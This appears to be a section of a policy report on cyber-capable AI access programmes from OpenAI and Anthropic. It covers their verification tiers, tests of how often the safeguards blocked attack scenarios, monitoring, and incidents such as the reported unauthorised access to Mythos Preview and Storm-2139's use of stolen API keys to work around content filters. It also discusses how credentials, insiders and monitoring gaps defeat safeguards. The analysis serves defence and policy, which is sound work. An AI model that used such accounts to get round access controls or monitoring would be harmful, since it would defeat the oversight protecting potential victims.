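The August fault doesn't seem to explain some similar complaints. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company says that Anthropic's programme approved him instantly, while OpenAI refused him several times after he had passed Persona's check. A teammate got in after trying on different devices. The researcher suspected that he was refused because he had mistakenly applied through the form for organisations. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another user says that OpenAI removed his approval in July only because his paid plan had lapsed, and that he then got stuck at a request to retry verification.

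Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm these accounts, and a malicious applicant could write the same complaint. People whose applications go smoothly also have little reason to post about it, so the threads can't provide a false rejection rate. They do show how a refusal looks to an applicant who believes he is honest. The researcher at the large company said support told him that it couldn't give a reason and that the programme had no retries or appeals, although the application page kept telling him to try again.

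OpenAI has good reasons for some of this. If it told applicants which check they failed, forgers would learn what to improve. If support staff could reverse a decision, attackers would try to persuade them to do it.

Limiting retries is also reasonable. If a document check accepts 13.8% of fakes and each attempt is independent, a forger's chance of passing rises to about 36% over three attempts. A few retries also help honest applicants a great deal, since someone with a 15% chance of rejection each time has only about a 0.3% chance of failing all three. But repeated checks are rarely independent, and a worn card or a fault in the applicant's record will probably lead to a refusal every time.

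OpenAI has since softened its position a little. Its newer guidance lets users try again if the process offers another attempt. The eligibility page also shows problems with a plan or a security setting, which users can fix without learning anything that would help with forgery. Support still can't override a refusal or explain the checks behind it.

A better appeal would use new evidence instead of repeating the same test. A reviewer outside the ordinary support team could arrange a video call, ask for a different document or contact somebody who knows the applicant's work. This would be too expensive for every refusal, but OpenAI could begin with people it had already approved, including those who lost Blue in August. For a new applicant like the researcher at the large company, the reviewer could ask his employer to confirm his job. That wouldn't fully settle his case, because he wanted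 access for private research unconnected with his work.

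## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program: checking professional evidence and limiting each tier

The researcher OpenAI turned down said Anthropic's programme approved him instantly. The two identity checks look similar for individuals, since Anthropic also asks for government-issued photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. The programmes differ more for organisations, because Anthropic publishes a list of the professional evidence a team needs to use Claude for simulated attacks.

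The programme took its present form on 6 October 2026, when Anthropic merged two programmes it had run side by side for six months. Project Glasswing let organisations that maintain critical software use Claude Mythos, the company's most capable models for cybersecurity. It began in April with about 50 members, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. The original Cyber Verification Program gave vetted teams looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models, with a single level of access. The merged programme, described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), has three tiers.

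According to the same post, Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September, adds that the company has temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it tries to reduce false positives. A wider margin blocks more honest security work, so more people have to apply to the programme and its reviewers have more applications to judge.

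### Three tiers

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
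| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand | None |

Every tier includes the newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, so the tiers differ in what the safeguards allow. In Daybreak, by contrast, the newer models mostly require the higher tier. To qualify for Specialized Access, an electricity company must show that it is authorised to test grid systems and describe the work that Red Team Access would block. Running a grid is not enough. Applicants who ask for a higher tier and qualify for a lower one get the lower one while they wait.

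In all three tiers, Anthropic prohibits:

- mass destruction of data or devices;
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working;
- damage in the physical world;
- extortion;
- election interference;
- any request with stated malicious intent.

A prohibition may be enough for an honest firm, but stopping a dishonest one requires detecting the violation. The last item on the list catches only people who admit what they are doing. Technical controls also support some of the prohibitions. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), real-time blocks still apply to Red Team users who try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems.

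The user caps limit how many accounts a thief could steal or an insider could misuse. Every administrator counts towards the cap, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it removes someone. Organisations may add only members of the team named in the application. Defense Access has no comparable limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan it covers every user in the organisation, including people who never do security work, because the plan cannot separate them.

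### Evidence that the applicant doesn't control

Anthropic tells applicants to link to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, a certification directory or the issuer's own page. If no public link exists, they should upload the full, dated document. A screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

Anyone with image-editing software can put a new name on a picture of a professional certificate, and a reviewer who has only the picture has nothing to check it against. If the reviewer looks in the issuer's directory instead, the forger would have to change the issuer's records to succeed. A well-kept directory also shows whether a certificate has expired, which an old scan does not. But a forger can still claim that no public link exists and upload a false document, so the reviewer needs to know which issuers publish directories.

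The name on the evidence must match the organisation or person under review, so that an applicant can't use somebody else's registry entry. A criminal could still apply under the listed firm's name, so Anthropic also asks for the legal name, address and business registration number, and tells organisations to apply from an account on their own email domain. An impostor would need control of an address on that domain, or a domain similar enough to fool the reviewer.

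### A small testing firm applies

Suppose five people run a firm called Alder Testing, which looks for weaknesses in the websites of local businesses. It applies for Red Team Access. A well-known firm needs only one of four proofs in its own name:

- a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that assigns numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws;
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams;
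- a recent credit in CVE for reporting a flaw;
- a recognised testing accreditation.

Alder has none of these, so it needs everything in the next table.

| What Alder submits | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A business registration at least one year old | The company exists and nobody created it last week | Who controls it now, and whether it has done any work |
| Public information about its testing services | It presents itself to customers as a testing firm | Whether it has customers, since Alder wrote the page |
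| At least two testers with offensive security certificates | Two people have passed exams in breaking into systems | Whether they still work there, and what they do with the skill |
| A redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months | Somebody probably hired Alder for a test | Whether the next target will have agreed |

The one-year rule works like the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe. A fraudster who loses access can't come back next month through a new company unless he already has an older one in reserve. But a new, honest firm also has to wait a year, however experienced its founders are.

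The four documents together are much harder to fake than any one of them, if the reviewer compares them. The certified testers should appear in the issuer's directory, and the client should be a real business that confirms the job when called. If the reviewer only checks that each document is present, one person could invent the website and the reference in an afternoon.

The route for better-known firms may be easier to abuse, because a single recent CVE credit can replace all four documents. A credit is good evidence of skill, which capable attackers also have. Credits may also be getting easier to earn. Glasswing members used Mythos to find at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and anyone with a good enough model can now report flaws. Anthropic says that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so a reviewer can still ask for more evidence from a firm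 with one credit and no visible customers.

Alder must also attest to its security controls, including phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices and background checks on staff. An attestation is the firm's own statement, so it is probably useful mainly because Anthropic can remove a firm that lied and an honest firm will notice which controls it lacks.

Every document in the table describes the past, so none of them shows what anyone at Alder will do after approval, and better documents of the same kind would not either. A tester with a clean background check may later run up debts and sell access, or the founders may sell the company to someone with other plans.

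As the GTG-1002 case suggested, evidence that each new target has agreed to a test would help more. Anthropic requires in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but its list for testing firms doesn't include this. A firm could file each client's signed permission before a test, with the dates and network addresses it covers, and Anthropic could then compare the permission with what Claude was attacking. Some clients would object to a third party knowing about their tests, and the filing would slow urgent work, but these drawbacks seem acceptable for the most dangerous tasks.

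If Anthropic refuses Alder, the firm can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. This helps honest applicants more than OpenAI's limited retries do, but it allows a forger about 50 attempts a year. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the forger would have a 64% chance of being approved at least once that year. But a reviewer who can see the earlier applications should become more suspicious each time, so it matters that Anthropic links repeated applications from the same people.

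For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation together with the US government. The government may know about front companies and foreign intelligence links that no public registry shows, which makes this the hardest tier for a shell company to enter. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that existing Glasswing members move into this tier, and Help Net Security adds that they need no new approval for models they already use. An organisation admitted to Glasswing by mistake would therefore keep its access to those models.

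### What each tier let through in a test

Anthropic tested the tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations. It requires a model to plan a campaign, choose between branching options, respect constraints and recover from unexpected situations. Anthropic gave the model five attempts at each of ten challenges, for a total of 50 trials per access level.

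| Access | Trials that the safeguards blocked | Trials that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the programme | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 (8%) |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 (68%) |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the model's success rate without safeguards as 67.6%, practically the same as under Red Team Access. This baseline must come from a separate set of trials, because with 50 trials every rate is a multiple of 2%. ETV Bharat treats the baseline as representing Specialized Access, which is only roughly right because that tier also prohibits some activities.

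These results suggest that a malicious user who attempted 100 similar operations would complete about eight with Defense Access and about 68 with Red Team Access. On this measure, wrongly admitting eight attackers to Defense Access would do no more damage than admitting one to Red Team Access. It therefore makes sense for Anthropic to decide on Defense applications in two days and spend two weeks or more on the others.

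The ratio probably understates the danger of Defense Access, however. An attacker could use Claude to confirm that a flaw is real, which the tier permits, and do the rest himself or with a model that has no safeguards. Anthropic's figures count a trial as blocked whether the safeguards stopped it early or late, so they don't show how much help he would get first.

Under Red Team Access the safeguards blocked nothing, so the remaining protection comes from Claude's own refusals and from whatever Anthropic does after admission. The refusals look too weak to rely on if a reviewer approves the wrong applicant. When tested as a software agent without Anthropic's production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, according to the system card. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security tasks, which is what an approved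 tester wants.

Fifty trials leave a lot of uncertainty. Four successes in 50 are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 19%, and a true rate of 6% would produce no successes in 50 trials about one time in 20. The real uncertainty is greater, because five attempts at the same challenge are not independent. All four Defense successes could have come from one challenge that the classifiers failed to recognise.

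The test also provides little evidence about attackers who adapt. Neither news report mentions anyone disguising a task, splitting it across conversations or rewording a prompt after a block. The safeguards recognised the opening prompts in all 50 trials and blocked them, but a determined attacker would try others. The test does not measure how often Defense Access blocks legitimate malware analysis, which is what most of its users will care about.

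Anthropic ran the test on its own product, and Irregular keeps the challenges private so that they don't leak into training data. That is a good reason, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Anthropic could give a group of outside testers ordinary Defense accounts and let them attempt the same challenges by any method they liked. If their success rate were low, that would be much stronger evidence than the 8%.

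### Controls after admission

Since the evidence can't show what users will intend later, Anthropic has to monitor those it approves. It requires them to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. The retained data also makes it possible to use the defence that Brown and colleagues tested, which compares a user's most suspicious requests over a long period.

Organisations already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the programme with zero retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic used to tell customers with zero retention to open a separate workspace and turn retention on there. The current exception is more convenient for them but harder to justify, because investigators would have much less to read if a thief took over one of their accounts. Real-time blocks still apply, but in the benchmark they stopped nothing under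 Red Team Access.

A planned service called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control while Anthropic's safeguards continue to work. Anthropic expected to launch it in autumn 2026, but its help page still described the service as forthcoming in early December.

Administrators keep approved work in its own workspace or role. In Anthropic's developer console, they can't assign the programme to the default workspace, which prevents them from giving it to everyone by mistake. If Alder keeps its invoicing software in another workspace, a thief who steals that software's credential gets only ordinary Claude. Anthropic also recommends a separate workspace for each tier, so that developers who need help with malware analysis don't also get help writing exploits.

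Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems, which surprises some security firms because they test other people's. Alder would have to apply again to use Claude on behalf of clients, which Anthropic calls a managed service. Its staff could then run Claude and give clients a finished report, but clients could not write prompts or see the model's raw output. Anthropic can remove organisations that serve clients without this approval.

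Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user with direct access can steer the model towards harm, while someone who receives only a patch or an alert has far less to work with. Anthropic therefore accepts applications for defensive products that give customers only outputs of this kind, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model. Without that restriction, a single approved reseller could give thousands of unvetted people access to the model with looser safeguards. The proxy networks in the distillation campaigns show that a market for resold access exists. The rule depends on detecting resale, though, and an approved employee can still share her access with a friend. The next section covers that problem and the April 2026 incident involving Mythos.

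API keys are another weak point, because a program can use one from anywhere. Under the rules in force in early December, keys for Defense Access must expire within seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average. That is much safer than a key that never expires, but Claude needed only one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw for the GTG-1002 group.

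From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will ban long-lived keys and will require phishing-resistant login, which the higher tiers already require. Anthropic recommends replacing the keys with Workload Identity Federation, which gives a program a temporary pass after it proves which approved cloud account it is running in. Someone who copies the pass can use it only briefly and would have to break into the customer's cloud account to get another. Administrators must already turn off API keys for Red Team and Specialized workspaces in the developer console.

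These settings are easier to trust than the written attestations, because the console checks some of them and keeps a workspace inactive until it complies. Background checks and device control still depend on the organisation's own statements.

### Disputes over privacy and admission

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes an arrangement in which specialists accept closer surveillance of their work in exchange for fewer filters. A penetration tester's conversations may contain a working method for getting into a client's network, so a store of them would be valuable to the attackers the programme tries to keep out. The client may also never have agreed to let Anthropic hold this information.

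Anthropic replies that monitoring makes looser safeguards acceptable and that customer-controlled storage is on the way. The argument for monitoring is convincing. The new storage option will help eligible organisations that run their own cloud storage, but a firm like Alder will probably continue to leave details of its clients' security flaws with Anthropic. Keeping unflagged conversations for only a short time would reduce the risk for everyone, though it would make slow attacks somewhat harder to detect.

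Small and independent researchers have a stronger complaint about access. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, so a freelance penetration tester can't get Red Team Access under her own name, whatever her record. If she registers a company, she has to wait a year and find a second certified tester. Anthropic says this limit on individuals applies "at this time". The limit has some security reason, since a person working alone has no colleague who might notice misuse. But plenty of legitimate testers work alone, and Anthropic could start by admitting those whose clients confirm each test.

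The top tier, Specialized Access, is harder for researchers outside the United States to obtain. A foreign power company that applies has to accept a review involving the US government, and it may not want to describe the weak points of its grid to another country. The US government can also restrict access after it has been granted. In 2026 it issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a notice from Anthropic, although Mythos 5 was available again to some customers by August. Foreign defenders who rely on these models therefore depend on the decisions of the US government as well as Anthropic's.

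The organisations Anthropic added to Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access. But these are large institutions, and admitting them does little for an independent researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo.

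Anthropic also offers results to people it won't give the model to. In August it announced $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free regular scans, along with a programme that sends engineers to help operators of critical infrastructure. For a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, a free list of flaws with suggested patches may be more useful than a tier she has no time to use. Such a list doesn't help someone whose job is to attack systems with permission. Anthropic estimated in June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

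Glasswing's results give some idea of what is lost when capable defenders are excluded. Members and Anthropic's own scans have found more than 33,000 flaws so far rated critical or high severity. This count comes from Anthropic's survey of some of its partners, fewer than half of whom reported how many flaws they had patched, so the actual security gain is uncertain. Still, each capable defender left out presumably has serious flaws that nobody has found yet.

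Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the question of who should make these choices. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Now they also compete on access to models, and Anthropic and OpenAI help decide who gets it. Anthropic has a commercial interest beyond selling the model, because it offers its own code scanner, Claude Security, while deciding which other firms may build security products with looser safeguards. It reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies.

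Somebody has to decide who gets access, and a company that will be blamed for misuse has a good reason to decide carefully. The criteria published since the Axios article also leave part of the judgement to outsiders, because accreditation bodies and the CVE catalogue determine much of what counts as proof. Involving a government provides a check on the company but creates the problem for foreign applicants. Having a second provider helps a little, as it did for the researcher whom OpenAI refused and Anthropic approved, but it also gives an attacker another provider to try.

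An outside appeal would address the conflict of interest more directly. A reviewer with no stake in either company's products could examine refusals and withdrawals in confidence, without telling applicants which check they had failed. Anthropic could also publish approval rates by country and organisation size. This would reveal little to forgers and would show whether small and foreign applicants are approved less often.

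## Genuine access in the wrong hands

A provider can review applicants before granting access, but other people can still end up using that access. This happened in two recent incidents without anyone having to forge a document or deceive a reviewer. In April 2026, a small online group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's credentials. In the summer of 2024, a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 made abusive images with API keys stolen from Microsoft's customers.

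### Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The group collected information about unreleased AI models in a private Discord channel.

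Bloomberg relied on documents, screenshots, a live demonstration and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Anthropic confirmed much less in the statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

| Question | Anthropic's statement | Bloomberg's report |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders get in? | Anthropic is investigating a report that they did | Yes, on 7 April, and they have used the model regularly since |
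| How? | The report concerns the environment of an outside vendor | With the credentials of a member who works for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, plus details from an earlier data breach |
| How far did they get? | No sign of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on Anthropic's own systems | They can also use other unreleased Anthropic models |
| What did they do? | Not addressed | Nothing related to cybersecurity |

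The live demonstration is fairly good evidence that the group could use some restricted model. It doesn't show how the group got access or what its members had done before a journalist was watching.

The data breach was at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI models. The group reportedly used details from the breach to learn how Anthropic names its models' web addresses, then guessed the address of Mythos from that pattern. Guessing the address should be of little use, because the server still has to check the visitor's credential and whether it covers that model.

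None of the reports establishes whether the contractor had permission to use Mythos. If the contractor did, they shared access they legitimately held. If not, the vendor's system probably let users open any model they could find, which breaks the rule of denying access by default. The Next Web blames the gap between Anthropic's controls and the vendor's, which fits either explanation.

The group reportedly said it acted out of curiosity. SiliconANGLE reports that the group also avoided offensive tasks to evade detection. Both claims seem to come from the group or someone close to it, and only the logs could confirm them.

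*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's claim that the group still had access when the story appeared, two weeks after the launch. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco) said the investigation was ongoing and the full scope of the access was unclear. The outcome of the investigation and the identity of the vendor involved remain unclear.

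### Storm-2139

In July 2024, Microsoft's AI incident team noticed that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys then appeared on an anonymous message board, as Microsoft recounted in May 2025.

The keys belonged to customers of the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), customers must meet eligibility criteria to use the service and need further approval to get full control of its content filters, which is close to an access tier.

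Microsoft alleges that the group used the stolen keys to access the service as those customers, then worked around the filters to produce thousands of harmful images. It doesn't allege that any of the keys came from a customer approved to relax the filters. Such a key would have been more useful to the group, which could have relaxed them instead of evading them. Microsoft also lets some approved customers turn off abuse monitoring, in which case it stores none of their prompts. If one of their keys were stolen, investigators would have much less to examine.

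Microsoft's accounts of the theft differ slightly. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the group scraped exposed credentials from public websites. Programmers sometimes accidentally publish keys they have written into their code, and criminals run software that searches for them. In the complaint, however, Microsoft concedes that it doesn't know exactly how the group got all the keys. It adds that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in information from data breaches, so some keys may have come from private systems.

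Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators who built the tools, providers who supplied them, and users. Providers often sold access in tiers that differed in service and price. According to one email to Microsoft's lawyers, a single resale service had more than 3,500 users. That figure is doubtful because several such emails came from suspected members trying to blame each other.

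Some people seem to have wanted only free use of the models. Of the seven users listed in the complaint, three gained access but didn't appear to make anything that broke Microsoft's rules. The customers still lost money, because the group's requests used up balances those customers had paid for.

Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction that allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. A Microsoft spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company could now redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators (*Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*). Microsoft had also obtained faster access to evidence.

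In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. In May it was still looking for other defendants and referring people to law enforcement. The current status of the case is unclear. There seems to be no reported judgment, so the claims remain allegations.

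The seizure disturbed the group. Members blamed each other, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft takes this as evidence that the seizure was a powerful deterrent, but it also predicts in its complaint that the defendants would probably resume if they obtained more stolen keys.

### What the holder inherits

In both incidents, the service decided what to allow based on something that can pass to someone else, such as an account, a key or a network location like a vendor's internal system. Whoever holds it gets the owner's tier and good history.

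The table uses the direct trust formula from the Liverpool guardrail to show roughly how much that history would help a thief. It gives the number of requests the thief could make that the guardrail answers and then marks as bad before the score falls below the threshold. The settings are the same as in the earlier examples (n = 5 and a threshold of 0.8).

| Harmless messages already on the account | Bad requests answered |
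|---|---|
| 3, the minimum for a new account | 1 |
| 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 |

An attacker who builds his own record has to send about 20 harmless messages for each bad request. Someone who steals an account doesn't have to send any, because the owner already has. A company's API key can easily have a history of 100,000 requests, so the most valuable accounts to steal are those of busy, honest customers.

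The thief's abuse is then recorded against the key's owner. When reviewers in Microsoft's abuse monitoring confirm a pattern of abuse, they email the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain. The customer may first learn of the theft from that email. A guardrail that automatically lowered the customer's tier would punish the victim, and the thief could move on to another key.

How the owner responds depends largely on whether they know about the other user. The victim of a theft wants it to stop and will probably investigate a strange bill or an unfamiliar login, but someone who has lent or sold access will explain the login away.

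### Which defence interrupts which step

The table applies six defences to both incidents. The Mythos column assumes that Bloomberg's report is accurate.

| Defence | Storm-2139 | Mythos Preview | Against a willing insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring keys or short-lived tokens | Stops the use of old keys | Ends access only when the contractor can't or won't renew it | Fails |
| Tokens bound to a device | Stops the use of copied keys | Stops the contractor handing over a copy | Fails if the insider lets others use the device |
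| Address allowlists | Stops requests from the group's own servers | Stops outsiders who connect from home, if the vendor checks | Fails if the insider relays requests |
| Per-person access | Doesn't stop the theft | Stops the contractor's credentials opening the model, if the job didn't require it | Fails if the job requires the model |
| Behaviour alerts | Can reveal misuse of a key | Might reveal extra users, but not offensive requests | Works only if the sharing looks unusual |
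| Fast revocation | Ends the use of each key once someone reports it | Ends access once someone identifies the account | Works after detection |

#### Keys and tokens

Microsoft offered a safer alternative to API keys when the thefts occurred. A program can sign in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, and send the token it receives instead of a key. Microsoft advises customers to do this for production work, or to replace their keys regularly. But keys are the default for most Azure services, and customers in a hurry often keep it. For a restricted tier, the provider should decide how customers authenticate.

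If a programmer accidentally publishes a token that lasts an hour, it will probably expire before a criminal finds it. But the program still has to prove its identity to get each new token. If it does so with a permanent password stored in the same code, the thief can take the password instead. Anthropic's recommended replacement for long-lived keys needs no such password because the customer's cloud account confirms the program's identity.

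Expiry alone is weaker but still useful. Microsoft dates the group's activity from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024, a span of 53 days. If keys had expired after seven days, as Anthropic requires for Defense Access, the group would have needed at least eight keys from the same customer to use that customer's account throughout. It could have got them from a customer who kept publishing new keys, but most customers would presumably have noticed sooner.

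With a device-bound token, the device signs each request, much as a hardware key signs a login in Daybreak, so a copy of the token is useless without the device. Malware can still send requests while it runs on the device. Binding is also awkward for programs on rented servers, because the servers may start and stop many times a day and each needs its own key.

#### Network addresses

An address allowlist, like OpenAI's check for GPT-6 Cyber, accepts requests only from approved networks. It would probably have stopped most of Storm-2139's requests, which came through the group's own servers. The list has to be narrow, because if a customer registers every address belonging to a large cloud company, an attacker can rent a server from that company and pass the check.

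According to Anthropic's statement, the reported access in the Mythos incident took place inside a vendor's environment. If Anthropic's servers trusted requests because they came from that vendor, anyone who got into the environment would have had the vendor's access. The vendor would need to check where its own users were connecting from, since Anthropic would see only the vendor's address.

#### Access for each person

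Approving a whole vendor gives access to people the provider has never heard of. With per-person access, the provider or the vendor keeps a list of named individuals and the models each one needs. A contractor who evaluates an older model can't open Mythos, even if they guess its address. If the contractor's job does include Mythos, the provider can at least see from the log whose credentials the outsiders used.

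Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture" and that policies fail. This criticism is fair for a rule that exists only in a vendor contract, but less so for a permission that the server checks on every request, because a user can't ignore the check.

Providers could also set up decoy addresses that follow the usual naming pattern but lead to no real model. Legitimate users would have no reason to visit one, so any request to it should raise an alarm. Decoys take little effort to set up and might have caught the group while it was guessing names. They wouldn't catch a contractor who already knew the right address.

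For API keys, the equivalent is a separate key for each program or team. This doesn't stop theft, but the customer can cancel one key without shutting down everything else.

#### Alerts on changes in behaviour

An alert compares an account's current use with its past use. If a company had used its key to summarise invoices and then began requesting pictures of celebrities at three in the morning, the change would be easy to notice. Microsoft noticed the prohibited images, but the three users who made nothing prohibited would have been harder to detect from the content of their requests alone.

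The same difficulty applies to the Mythos group if it really avoided offensive tasks. Monitoring could still have flagged several people using one login, or use outside the vendor's working hours. But on launch day there was no history of normal Mythos use to compare against. Anthropic's statement refers only to a report of unauthorised access, so it doesn't show whether the company had noticed anything before Bloomberg's story.

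False alarms limit what a provider can do with an alert. Suppose 2,000 people are allowed to use a restricted model and an alert wrongly flags 1% of them each day. Investigators would have to look into 20 honest people every day, perhaps for months, to find one person who had lent out a login. A sensible first response is to ask the user to log in again with their registered device. This takes an honest user less than a minute and stops a thief who has only a copied key, but an insider will pass the check.

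#### Revocation

Microsoft revoked the first stolen key it found, but the abuse continued with others. In the complaint, Microsoft argues that the group would have continued beyond September if it had not invalidated and replaced the customers' credentials. That is plausible, and it suggests that a provider that finds one stolen key should quickly look for related ones. The provider could also search public code for its customers' keys, as the thieves did, and cancel any it finds before someone misuses them.

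Cancelling a key breaks every program that depends on it, so customers may ask for a delay. A provider can make fast revocation easier to accept by giving each customer a second key in advance to switch to. Signed tokens can be harder to revoke than keys because their signatures still pass verification after the issuer withdraws them.

In the Mythos case, two weeks reportedly passed between first access and publication. Instant revocation would have made little difference during that time unless somebody knew which login to cancel. Revocation also can't recover answers the outsiders have already received.

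### The willing insider

Most of the defences in the table test whether the real holder is present, so an approved user who wants to share access can pass them. That user can renew an expiring token, sign with the registered device, connect from the right network and complete a live face check, then let someone else type.

Technical measures can make account sharing less convenient. If an access token works only on one device, outsiders have to use that device or send their requests through it, which slows them down and concentrates the traffic in one place. A daily usage limit also helps, because ten people sharing an account have to divide an allowance meant for one. Neither measure does much against an insider who asks a single dangerous question for someone else.

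The more people are approved, the more likely it is that one of them will lend out their access. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the companies Anthropic had admitted, and that a leak was "bound to happen". His further conclusion that China must already have the model is speculation, but his point about numbers is sound. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lending access in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of 100 people does so is about 10%. With 2,000 people it is about 86%.

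User caps, like those in Anthropic's current programme, reduce the risk per organisation, but the total risk still grows as the provider admits more organisations. A provider could give most approved people a lower tier and reserve the strongest model for those who need it that month. This would inconvenience defenders who suddenly need the strongest model during an intrusion, so the provider would have to let managers quickly grant temporary access.

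For the most dangerous tasks, the service could require a second approved person to confirm each request. An insider would then have to persuade or deceive that colleague, provided the colleague is honest and pays attention. But colleagues may approve each other's requests without reading them, and friends may collude. The delay would also be intolerable for ordinary work such as scanning code, though it seems reasonable for something like a planned attack on a power grid's control system, where the organisation ought to have a second person checking anyway.

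Contracts and logs also discourage some insiders from misusing their access. A contractor whose name is logged with every request could lose their job for lending a login to friends on Discord. This threat is weaker against someone who is about to leave or can claim that the credential was stolen. Device-bound tokens make that claim harder to believe, because a thief would have needed the device as well.
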